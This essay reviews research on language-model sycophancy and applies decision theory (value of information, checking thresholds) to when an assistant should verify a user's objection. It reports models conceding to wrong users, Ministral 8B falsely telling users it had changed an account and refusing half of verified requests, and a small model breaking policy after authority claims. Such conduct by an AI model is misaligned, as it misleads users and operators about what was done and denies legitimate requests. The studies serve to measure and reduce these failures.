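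Across all four kinds of pressure, *d′* was between 1.5 and 1.8 for the GPT-6 models and below 0.9 for the Ministral models and DeepSeek. Llama's concession rates are too close to 100% to give a reliable *d′*. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama is far larger than the smallest Ministral but conceded more often. Extra reasoning didn't obviously help either. Luna Pro reasons more than Luna but discriminated no better, although its hidden instructions make the comparison imperfect.

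These rates also show how much an assistant's own verdict should change *q*, the chance that the user is right. Dividing *H* by *F* gives the likelihood ratio of a concession, which is 11.5 for GPT-6 Luna facing simple disagreement, 1.4 for DeepSeek and almost exactly 1 for Llama. The library user's objection in the earlier example put *q* at 0.47. A concession from Luna would raise *q* to 0.91, while one from DeepSeek would raise it only to 0.56 and one from Llama would leave it unchanged. If Luna thought again and kept its answer, *q* would fall only to 0.33, because Luna also resists more than half of the users who are right. Even one of the two most discerning models here would therefore still be wrong one time in three, though these exam results may not carry over to software libraries.

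Basta and colleagues also had a neutral user ask the model to double-check its answer, up to three times. GPT-6 Luna changed none of its correct answers and only 3% of its wrong ones, while the smallest Ministral changed 21% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In an older experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?" Luna is far steadier than that, but it almost never found its own mistakes when the user gave it no new information.

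Every kind of pressure produced more concessions than the neutral request did, but disagreement wasn't the only difference, because the neutral user also never proposed another answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. The paper audits SycEval, which had reported that models give way more to an objection that comes before their answer than to one that comes after. At SycEval's two mildest strengths of objection, only the earlier objection named an answer. When both named one, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests. A named answer gives a model something to test, so when users were right, some of their success may have come from naming the answer.

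The *d′* values also have limits. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right, so when it gives way to a user who is right, this may be partly because it was less sure of its answer. The models' stated confidence couldn't show whether this happened, because it was mostly between 83 and 99 out of 100 even for wrong answers. The models also asked the user a clarifying question in 17% of conversations, which may often have been sensible, but the scripted user never replied.

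### Citations, force and repetition

A model without tools can't check whether a book cited by a user exists. Five of the seven models conceded more often when users cited a source than when they simply disagreed. Citations also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. DeepSeek changed the most, conceding to 55% of wrong users who simply disagreed and 97% of those who cited a source.

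Users who were right cited real, often famous books, while users who were wrong cited invented ones. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them to discriminate better, but none of the models did. The drop in discrimination is therefore more striking than if both groups had cited the same mix of real and invented books. An assistant with a search tool could at least check whether a cited book existed.

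Stronger wording made little difference. Four people rated how much pressure each statement applied. As the rating rose, only Ministral 14B conceded reliably more often, and both GPT-6 models conceded less often. Repetition had more effect than wording. When users said "No, the answer is…" up to five times, Luna conceded to 25% of wrong users and 83% of right ones. Its *d′* was 1.61, almost the same as for simple disagreement, but its *c* fell from 0.92 to −0.13. Repetition made Luna easier to persuade without improving its judgement, as one would expect if repeating a claim adds little evidence.

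When asked afterwards whether the user's message had changed their answer, models usually acknowledged that it had. Ministral 8B denied it in 31% of the cases where it had conceded to a user who was wrong. The human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

### Changing an answer and changing an account

The same models behaved quite differently in a customer-service role. Basta and colleagues gave each model a policy that allowed it to change an account's email address only if the system reported the user had passed verification. A simulated user then pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing sources, repeating the request or saying other people agreed.

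Five models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama was one of them, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. The smallest Ministral broke the policy in 58 of its 672 counted unverified conversations, and 45 of those 58 violations followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified requests and falsely told the user it had made the change in another 20%.

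A high concession rate on exam questions therefore didn't predict unsafe actions. In the customer-service test, though, the system had already done the checking, and the policy required the model to trust the verification report. Llama may have resisted because it had this independent evidence, because it had a plain rule, or because the task was to act rather than answer a question. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, a model with almost no ability to judge users' claims can behave well if it has a trustworthy report and clear instructions for using it.

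### Telling the assistant to change only on evidence

Basta and colleagues tested whether an instruction could improve a model's judgement. The instruction told the model to treat insistence, status and other people's agreement as reasons to re-check its answer, not as reasons to change it. It also told the model to rework the problem if the user gave a specific argument, ask for one if the user gave none, and accept facts that only the user could know. The researchers tried this on GPT-6 Luna, Llama and the smallest Ministral, and compared it with no special instruction and with a one-line warning against simply agreeing.

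When users claimed expertise, Llama now accepted 11% of wrong corrections, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of right ones, down from 99%. With the same users, Luna accepted under 1% of wrong corrections, down from 7%, and 32% of right ones, down from 61%. When users simply disagreed, Luna's sensitivity (*d′*) fell from 1.64 to 1.27. The smallest Ministral hardly changed.

The instruction clearly improved a model's ability to tell right corrections from wrong ones in only one case, when users cited books to Llama. Llama had previously conceded to nearly everyone, but with the instruction it conceded to 97% of right users and 70% of wrong ones. In other cases, when the instruction had any effect, it mostly made models harder to persuade. Models were told to ask the user for reasons and to re-check, but the user never gave any reasons and the models had no tool for re-checking. The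 instruction might work better with a user who answers or a working search tool.

### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer

When a model gives way to a user, the cause may not be specific to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that models treat a user's claim much like any other information in the conversation, and give it too much weight. They took questions that four models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) had answered correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

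Every kind of source influenced the models. Credible sources had far more influence than the user, who had somewhat more than the acquaintance. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. These tendencies are roughly right, even though every suggested answer was wrong.

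To test whether models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would read the reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Separate tests confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that information.

This is good evidence against the idea that models predict what will please the current reader and answer accordingly. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreement, which could persist when nobody is watching. The instructions in both cases also stated that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any tendency to please.

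### Less sycophancy, less updating

A model can look less sycophantic because it adopts fewer claims from any source. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a claim when it came from the user and when it came from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus looks much better on a test of sycophancy. But Opus also adopted only 27% of the trustworthy sources' claims, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

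In half of these questions the model was wrong at first and the claim was correct, so a perfect judge would have adopted half of the claims. Opus must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the trustworthy sources' correct answers, and Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues assess a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, Sonnet had some excuse for accepting wrong answers from trustworthy sources, but much less for adopting 78% of users' unsupported claims.

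The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. From the billions of weights, or numbers learned in training, that each model has, they picked out 1,000 that seemed to promote giving way to users, avoided ones that mattered for ordinary answers, and set them to zero. When a user pushed back after an answer, Llama then switched to the user's wrong answer 49% of the time instead of 85%, and general abilities stayed largely intact. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size did not produce this drop in switching.

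The change also made the models less responsive to correct answers from reliable sources. In Llama, it reduced this useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. Measured in log odds, Llama's movement towards the correct answers fell by 53%, while its movement towards users' wrong answers fell by 35%. Qwen's results were better, with falls of 25% and 42% respectively. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights.

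A similar difficulty arises in training. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure, to change wrong answers when given evidence, or to do both. The results varied widely by model and subject. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut unwarranted changes by 33 percentage points, but also cut warranted changes by 54 points. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training cut unwarranted changes by 42 points and raised warranted ones by 10. Training for both goals improved both in nine of sixteen combinations of model and dataset, so the goals often conflict, but not always.

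In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions, with both correct and incorrect suggestions from the user. Assistants that were more willing to change their answers were not necessarily better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Anyone choosing between two assistants therefore needs to see how often each accepts correct suggestions and how often it accepts incorrect ones. A developer who advertises only a fall in sycophancy may have also made the assistant harder to correct.

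### Extra turns without new evidence

A longer reconsideration procedure can lower accuracy more than a simple request to reconsider. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. Asking the models to reconsider lowered accuracy in all six, by 1.8 percentage points on average. Asking them to list three reasons for their judgement and three against before deciding again lowered it by 3.5 points. When a user contradicted the model's answer, whatever it was, accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

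The sizes of these losses are not very reliable. By Jittham's own counts, contradiction turned 19% of all judgements from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points instead of 6. Most of the models were also not much better than chance at the task, and changing answers at random would lower the accuracy of any model that started above 50%. Reflection may therefore just add noise when there is nothing new to reflect on, rather than draw models towards error.

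Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came from a user as a follow-up than when they judged both answers side by side. An assistant could apply this with little effort by setting out the two answers together and judging them without regard to who proposed which. That might make it less inclined to accept the objection, but it would still be reconsidering without any facts it didn't already have.

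### Seeking approval or overweighting context

Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on people's ratings. The usual explanation is that this training teaches them to seek approval, which fits the OpenAI episode described earlier. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any training as assistants, when they had learned only to continue text, the models already abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure. Learning to follow instructions from example replies reduced this to between 51% and 61%.

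The later stage, which trains on preferences between replies, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three kinds of test), by an average of 4.2 points. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers' preference data may differ from a large company's. Agreement with users' opinions followed a different pattern, rising from about 72% before assistant training to between 80% and 92% after the models learned to follow instructions. That increase could reflect something closer to a wish to please, though it too mostly came before the preference stage.

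For factual disputes, most of this evidence favours the explanation that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation. This explains why experts and tools, as well as users, influence models, and why who sees the answer has little effect. Ma and colleagues found that the same correct evidence persuaded all four of their models less often when the user presented it as a personal belief than when it appeared as a reference note. If the models were mainly trying to please the user, the personal belief should have persuaded them more often.

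Approval-seeking, or at least some special deference to users, probably still plays a part. Users influenced models more than acquaintances did in Shapira and colleagues' tests, and more than third parties did in BASIL. Flattery may be a separate problem, since removing the 1,000 weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise or emotional validation.

The two explanations predict different effects of checking. If an assistant gives way to win approval, it may run a search and still side with the user, or search only for support for the user's view. The remedy would be to keep the user's preference out of the judgement, perhaps by having a separate process compare the two answers with the search result. If the assistant instead gives too much weight to whatever it reads, a search should help more, because the assistant usually gives the result more weight than the user's word, but it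 would also give that weight to a wrong result. A developer who had suppressed sycophancy by making the model stubborn might also find that it ignored good results, as Gemini 3 reportedly did with its own searches about the date.

The assistant should run the search itself rather than rely on the user's account of one. Most of the models that Shapira and colleagues tested shifted nearly as much when a user merely said that a lookup tool had returned an answer as when the tool had actually returned it.

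## Calculating whether a check is worth its cost

A search takes time and can return a wrong answer, so an assistant needs a way to decide whether to run one. It starts from *q*, its estimate of the chance that the user is right after hearing the objection, which was 0.47 for the library user. It also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be, how long the check would take and how reliable it is.

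Let *H* be the loss from holding when the user is right, and *C* the loss from conceding when the user is wrong. (This *H* is unrelated to the concession rate *H* of signal detection theory.) Any unit works if it is used throughout, and the library example uses minutes of the user's time. Suppose the user would lose ten minutes to the failed program if the assistant wrongly held, or to the needless rewrite if it wrongly conceded. Then *H* and *C* are both 10, and the loss from a right answer is 0.

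An assistant that can't check should compare the expected loss from holding its position, *qH*, with the expected loss from conceding, (1 − *q*)*C*. The two are equal when *q* is *C*/(*H* + *C*), which is 0.5 here, so the assistant should hold if *q* is lower and concede if it is higher. Doctors have long used the same threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* describes as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have equal expected utility.

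### The most a check could be worth

The standard measures of what information is worth come from Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book of 1961 that set out to make the theory of probability and utility usable on practical sampling problems. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth for certain before acting. An assistant that knew the truth would lose nothing, so its EVPI is whatever it now expects to lose by making the better of its two choices:

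EVPI = the smaller of *qH* and (1 − *q*)*C*

For the library user, the EVPI is 4.7 minutes. No check can be worth more than that, so if every available check would take longer, the assistant can rule them all out without estimating their reliability. The EVPI is highest when holding and conceding look equally good, and falls towards zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1.

Real checks are fallible. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing the result of a particular fallible check before acting. It excludes the cost of the check. Let *s* be the chance that the check supports the user when the user is right, and *t* the chance that it supports the assistant when the assistant is right. Suppose the check is to inspect the installed library, which takes one minute, so *k* = 1. The assistant may inspect a copy that the program doesn't use, so suppose *s* = *t* =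 0.9.

Consider 850 conversations in which a user like this one objects, with the user right in 400 and the assistant right in 450. At 10 minutes per mistake, the assistant loses 4,000 minutes if it always holds and 4,500 if it always concedes. If it inspects the library and follows the result, it wrongly holds in 40 conversations and wrongly concedes in 45, losing 850 minutes. The check therefore saves 3,150 minutes compared with always holding, which gives an EVSI of 3.71 minutes per conversation. Subtracting the minute the check takes leaves a net gain of 2.71 minutes.

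### The checking range

The same comparison works for any *q*. An assistant that checks and follows the result expects to lose *q*(1 − *s*)*H* from users who are right but whom the check fails to support, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)*C* from users who are wrong but whom it does support. It also pays *k* every time. Checking is therefore better than holding when

*qH* > *q*(1 − *s*)*H* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)*C* + *k*

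Collecting the terms in *q* gives the lower limit of the checking range, which is the set of values of *q* for which the check is worth more than it costs:

lower limit = [*k* + (1 − *t*)*C*] / [*sH* + (1 − *t*)*C*]

Checking is better than conceding when (1 − *q*)*C* exceeds the same total, which gives the upper limit:

upper limit = [*tC* − *k*] / [*tC* + (1 − *s*)*H*]

The assistant should hold its position below the range and concede above it. With *H* = *C* = 10, *s* = *t* = 0.9 and *k* = 1, the range is from 0.2 to 0.8.

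Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this pair of limits for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer called the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) states the same algebra as above, with "the patient is ill" in place of "the user is right" and "treat" in place of "concede". It traces part of the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce considered only places where tornadoes are rare, so he did not need an upper limit.

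The three library users from earlier fall on different sides of these limits. The first row of the table shows the assistant's position before anyone objects.

| Situation | *q* | EVPI | EVSI | EVSI minus cost | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has objected | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | Keep the answer |
| A habitual objector disagrees | 0.13 | 1.29 | 0.29 | −0.71 | Hold |
| An ordinary user disagrees | 0.47 | 4.71 | 3.71 | 2.71 | Check |
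| A user reading the installed code disagrees | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | Concede |

An ordinary user's objection raises the value of the check from zero to 3.71 minutes. The objection changes only the assistant's confidence. The assistant was fairly sure of its answer before the objection and isn't afterwards, so the result of the check can now change what it does. A strong enough objection makes checking pointless again, because the assistant should then take the user's word.

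The check in the first row has a value of zero even though it would be informative. If it supported the assistant's answer, the chance that the answer was wrong would fall from 0.10 to about 0.01. If it went against the answer, that chance would rise to exactly 0.50, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Neither result makes a new answer strictly better, so the check gains nothing. The engineer Ronald Howard argued in 1966 that a measure of information based only on probabilities, and not on consequences, can't show what the information is worth to a decision-maker. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this point to AI agents that question their users until the agents are no longer very uncertain. Such an agent may score a question highly even if the answer has no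 bearing on the task.

A result that supports the user is nine times as probable (0.9/0.1) if the user is right as if the user is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the user is right by nine. The opposite result divides them by nine. When the two losses are equal, the assistant changes its decision at even odds, so a free check can alter the decision only if the odds start between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, which means a *q* between 0.1 and 0.9. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same construction for tuberculosis, where an imperfect test splits a single treatment threshold in two. The cost of the check narrows the assistant's range further, in this example to between 0.2 and 0.8.

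### What cost and stakes do to the range

The next table keeps the check's reliability at 0.9 and varies the cost and the losses.

| *H* | *C* | *k* | Checking range | Habitual objector (0.13) | Ordinary user (0.47) | User reading the code (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 | Hold | Check | Concede |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | none | Hold | Hold | Concede |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Check | Check | Concede |
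| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.42 | Check | Concede | Concede |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.58 to 0.98 | Hold | Hold | Check |

When the check costs four minutes, the two limits meet at 0.5 and the range vanishes. In general, a check is worth most when *q* equals *C*/(*H* + *C*), and its EVSI there is

(*s* + *t* − 1) × *HC* / (*H* + *C*)

With losses of 10, the maximum is 4 minutes. A check that takes longer is never worth running, however uncertain the assistant is. The factor *s* + *t* − 1, which statisticians call the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one no better than chance.

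Multiplying both losses by ten widens the range to between 0.11 and 0.89, but no further increase can widen it past 0.1 and 0.9. Beyond those points, the check is too unreliable to overturn what the assistant already thinks, whatever the stakes. A more reliable check also widens the range. With *s* = *t* = 0.99, the range is 0.11 to 0.89 at the original stakes and 0.02 to 0.98 with losses of 100.

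Unequal losses shift the range of *q* in which a check is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant has said that a sauce contains no peanuts, and a user with an allergy replies that it does. Wrongly holding to the claim could make the user ill, while wrongly conceding would only lead them to change sauces, so *H* might be 100 and *C* 10. If *q* is 0.47, the assistant does best to concede at once. Conceding has an expected loss of 5.3, compared with 6.2 for checking and following the result, because the check fails to support one in ten of the users who are right, and each such failure carries a loss of 100.

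Conceding here means acting as though the user were right, by suggesting another sauce, without necessarily believing that this one contains peanuts. An assistant that couldn't check should concede to any user with a *q* above 0.09, even if it thought the user was probably mistaken. This isn't sycophancy, because the assistant concedes due to the size of the possible harm and would do the same for a user whose approval it didn't care about. It would become sycophancy if the assistant also said that the sauce contained peanuts.

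In the last row, conceding is the dangerous choice. The assistant has said that a program still uses a certain database table, and the user says that nothing uses it and wants it deleted. At a *q* of 0.47, the assistant should leave the table alone. A check that is right nine times in ten doesn't change that, because it would clear one in ten tables that are in use for deletion. The assistant needs a check that rarely makes that mistake. Raising *t* to 0.99 while leaving *s* at 0.9 lowers the bottom of the range from 0.58 to 0.20, so checking becomes the right response. In the peanut case, *s* needs to be high instead.

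The middle user's objection has the same *q* in every row, but the right response is to hold, check or concede depending on the row. For the same reason, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to agents that ask the user a question whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Such thresholds are brittle and must be retuned for each task, and a rule based on confidence alone ignores the stakes.

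*H* and *C* should also account for what happens after the reply. If the user will run the code within seconds and see the error, a wrong answer does very little harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this into an agent that chooses between asking and acting, and asks only when asking has the higher net value. When users can easily correct a mistake afterwards, the calculation often favours acting first, but they can't correct it after deleting a table or eating the sauce.

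### If the check is free

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change which act is best. This roughly supports the idea that an assistant should always check when checking is free. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity.

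Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. The horses seem equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected loss of 50 cents and it is better not to bet. But horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and horse B has the same chance if it is sunny. Someone who first checks an accurate forecast can bet on the favoured horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

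The proof generalises this. The act the decision-maker would have chosen without looking is still available after every result, so choosing the best act for each result must do at least as well in every case, and therefore on average. In mathematical terms, as Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that can pick the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that has to impose a single regime on all states. The two do equally well if the same regime is best everywhere, just as a check is worthless if the same reply is best whatever the result.

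Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of the theorem in an unpublished note from the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem is about expectations, so a free check can still mislead in a particular case. One of its conditions, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, is that the decision-maker must be certain of responding properly to whatever the evidence turns out to be. An AI assistant is most likely to break this condition. Suppose that *q* is only 0.05, the check is free and right nine times in ten, and the assistant adopts whatever the check returns. It would expect to lose 0.5 minutes by holding but 1 minute by checking, because most results that favour the user would be wrong. An assistant that weighed such a result properly would raise *q* to about 0.32 and still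 hold. The models described earlier that gave very heavy weight to any credible source might do better without the search, at least on questions they seldom get wrong.

Neth shows that merely suspecting such a failure can make it rational to refuse free information, even for people who in fact always revise their beliefs correctly. Neth also notes that the theorem doesn't cover decisions about whether somebody else should learn something. A developer who gives an assistant a search tool is making such a decision, so the developer can't rely on Good's theorem and has to find out how the assistant handles results.

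The check must also not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an old film joke in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. An assistant could make the same mistake by calling a function that deletes files just to see whether it accepts an argument. Reading the function's definition is safer. In Schwarz's milder example, finding out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography spoils the novel.

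Other exceptions are more contested. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in sixty directions. A viewer can read it only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the viewer can tell only that the number is 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. The viewer therefore accepts a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even, and loses. When the number is even, the viewer accepts the matching bet on odd and loses that too, so anyone who knows this in advance should prefer not to look. The example assumes that people can't always tell exactly what evidence they have, which some philosophers deny.

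Good's proof also assumes a particular theory of choice. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be a sign of, a person may refuse to look inside a box that a predictor filled after predicting what they would do. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under the plausible theories of how people with imprecise beliefs should decide, the theorem doesn't hold for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities. The predictor case hardly matters for an assistant looking up a library function, because nobody has altered the library in anticipation of the search. Imprecise beliefs matter more, because an assistant may honestly be able to say only that *q* is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

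### When the numbers are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows *q*, *H*, *C*, *s* or *t*. Learning them from experience is also slow. *ToolGate* (2026), which studies when agents that work with images should call their tools, notes that one run can't reveal the exact value of a call, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

The assistant only needs to judge how many times worse a mistake is than a check, because multiplying *H*, *C* and *k* by the same number leaves both limits unchanged. Many errors in the inputs also don't affect the decision. The table below starts with the ordinary library user and changes one input at a time.

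| Input | Value in the example | Values for which checking remains best |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user is right (*q*) | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Loss from wrongly holding (*H*) | 10 | 3.6 to 80 |
| Loss from wrongly conceding (*C*) | 10 | 3.1 to 61 |
| Cost of the check (*k*) | 1 | up to 3.7 |
| Reliability of the check (*s* and *t* together) | 0.90 | 0.63 or more |

The estimate of *q* depended on a likelihood ratio of 8 for the objection, but any ratio from 2.25 to 36 would have led to the same decision. The decision would also have been the same for any prior probability between 0.67 and 0.97 that the assistant was right.

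The other two users are closer to a limit. For the habitual objector, checking becomes the better choice if *H* is above about 16 instead of 10, or if the check is right more than 97% of the time. For the user who is reading the code, it becomes better if *C* is above about 21. But an error just large enough to change the decision does little harm, because the two options are worth nearly the same near a limit. If *q* is really 0.25 and the assistant takes it to be 0.15, it will hold, with an expected loss of 2.5 minutes instead of the 2 it would lose by checking.

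Large errors about *q* waste the most time, and an overconfident assistant makes them regularly. With a prior of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would put the ordinary user's *q* at 0.07 and keep its answer. It would then lose 4.7 minutes per objection instead of 2, and its own calculation would never reveal the mistake, because a *q* of 0.07 implies that checking isn't worthwhile. If it mistook the user who is reading the code for a habitual objector, it would lose 9 minutes instead of 1. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise concludes that agents need calibrated priors, meaning starting probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true, to make appropriate decisions.

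Changing one input at a time can also make the case for checking look stronger than it is. The check is still worthwhile at probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 if it costs 2 instead of 1, or if both losses are 5 instead of 10. If both changes apply, that range vanishes. Böttcher and Felder vary the probability of disease and the balance of benefit and harm from treatment together, which reveals such combined effects.

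The values of *s* and *t* should describe how reliable the check is when a user has objected, which may differ from its usual reliability. If users tend to object because they have read a certain outdated web page, a search may well return the same page. If that lowers *t* from 0.9 to 0.5, the range shrinks to 0.43–0.67, and the net gain for the ordinary user falls from 2.71 to 0.59. Inspecting the installed library avoids this problem because it doesn't draw on anything the user might have misread on the web.

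Developers can use the same method to decide which guess to improve. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the expected value of partial perfect information, the most that learning one uncertain input could be worth. Suppose a developer thinks that wrongly holding loses either 10 or 100 minutes, with equal probability, and that *q* is 0.47. Using the average of 55, the assistant would check every time and lose 4.1 minutes on average. If it knew the actual loss in each case, it would check when the loss was 10 minutes and concede when it was 100, which would reduce its average loss to 3.6 minutes. Learning the loss is worth about half a minute per objection, far less than the 2.7 minutes that checking saves in the original example.

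The formulas can undervalue a check because they assume that either the user or the assistant is right. In the earlier example, where the maintainers might have renamed the argument to something neither party had in mind, the chances of being right were 58% for the assistant, 31% for the user and 10% for neither. If any wrong name carries a loss of 10, the expected loss is 4.2 for holding and 6.9 for conceding. An inspection that finds the true name nine times in ten has an expected loss of only 1, partly because it can find a name that neither party proposed.

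### Delay, privacy and who pays

The single number *k* combines several different costs. *Calibrate-Then-Act* lists delay, computing resources and a worse user experience among the costs of tool use, and Dong and colleagues add the mental effort of answering an agent's question. Users bear most of these costs even when the assistant's first answer was right, so *k* counts in full whatever the result.

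How much a delay matters can depend on the user's situation. Someone waiting for a page to load loses a few seconds, but someone deciding whether to get off a train at the next station needs the answer before the train leaves that station. If the result arrives after that, it is useless for the decision, however accurate it is.

A loss of privacy is harder to measure in minutes. To settle a dispute about a drug's side effects, an assistant may have to send a search company words that reveal the user's illness. If the user would accept some loss of privacy for a better answer, the assistant can include that loss in *k*, which narrows the checking range. If the user hasn't agreed to the disclosure, or a law or an employer forbids it, the assistant should leave that check out of the calculation, however large the benefit, and consider others, such as a search that names the drug but nothing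 about the user.

The company that runs the assistant pays for the computing, but the user bears most of the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose the company bears the one-minute cost of the check in the library example and counts only a fifth of the user's losses. *H* and *C* are then 2 for the company, so inspecting the library is never worth more than 0.8. That is less than the cost of 1, so the assistant never inspects it. The company could therefore apply the rule perfectly and still build an assistant that searches too little for its users. This may partly explain failures like the one over Maduro's capture.

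### Checks that serve later users

A check can also benefit people other than the user who objected. Health economists regularly face this situation, because a trial is expensive and its result guides the treatment of all later patients. *The Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information of Three Influenza Vaccination Dosing Strategies* notes that although the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is calculated for a single patient, doctors can use the information for all patients who may benefit. The Dutch study *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* multiplied the EVPI per patient by the number of patients eligible in each of five years, from 53,140 in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024, and discounted the results by 4% a year.

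If an assistant's developer stores the results of checks, one check can guide the replies to all *n* users who have the same dispute about the same version of the library. The check still takes only *k* minutes, but the effect is the same as multiplying both losses by *n*. Inspecting the library takes 1 minute and saves 0.29 minutes per habitual objector, so it is worthwhile for four of them, where it saves 1.16 minutes, but not for one. A stored result is useful only while it stays true, so a fact about a library should expire when the maintainers release a new version, and a fact about today's news should expire much sooner. The developer also can't reuse a result that concerns one person's parcel or medical history.

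If a check couldn't change any reply, having more users doesn't make it worth running. When *q* is 0.1 and the check is right nine times in ten, its value is zero even for a million users. To help those users, the developer would need a more reliable check, such as reading the source code of each version as the maintainers release it.

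## What active learning adds: disagreement as a reason to query

Machine learning researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which a program can get the correct answer for only a few cases and has to choose which ones. In one of their best-known methods, the program requests the answer whenever different versions of it disagree. An assistant that checked the evidence after every objection from a user would follow much the same rule.

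A program that sorts documents or recognises speech normally learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Labelling is slow, and *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking up speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording. In active learning, the program therefore chooses which examples people should label. In one of Settles's demonstrations, a program learning to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey reached 81% accuracy with 30 labelled examples it had chosen, compared with 73% with 30 chosen at random.

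### Three ways to choose a question

The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. The program learns from the few labels it has and estimates the probability *p* that each unlabelled example belongs to a category. It then asks a person to label the examples with *p* closest to 0.5, learns from the answers and repeats the process. A common score for a candidate question is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

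entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Lewis and Gale sorted news headlines into rare categories, and their method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random selection to do equally well. Random selection does badly because, if one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, 500 random headlines will usually include none from that category.

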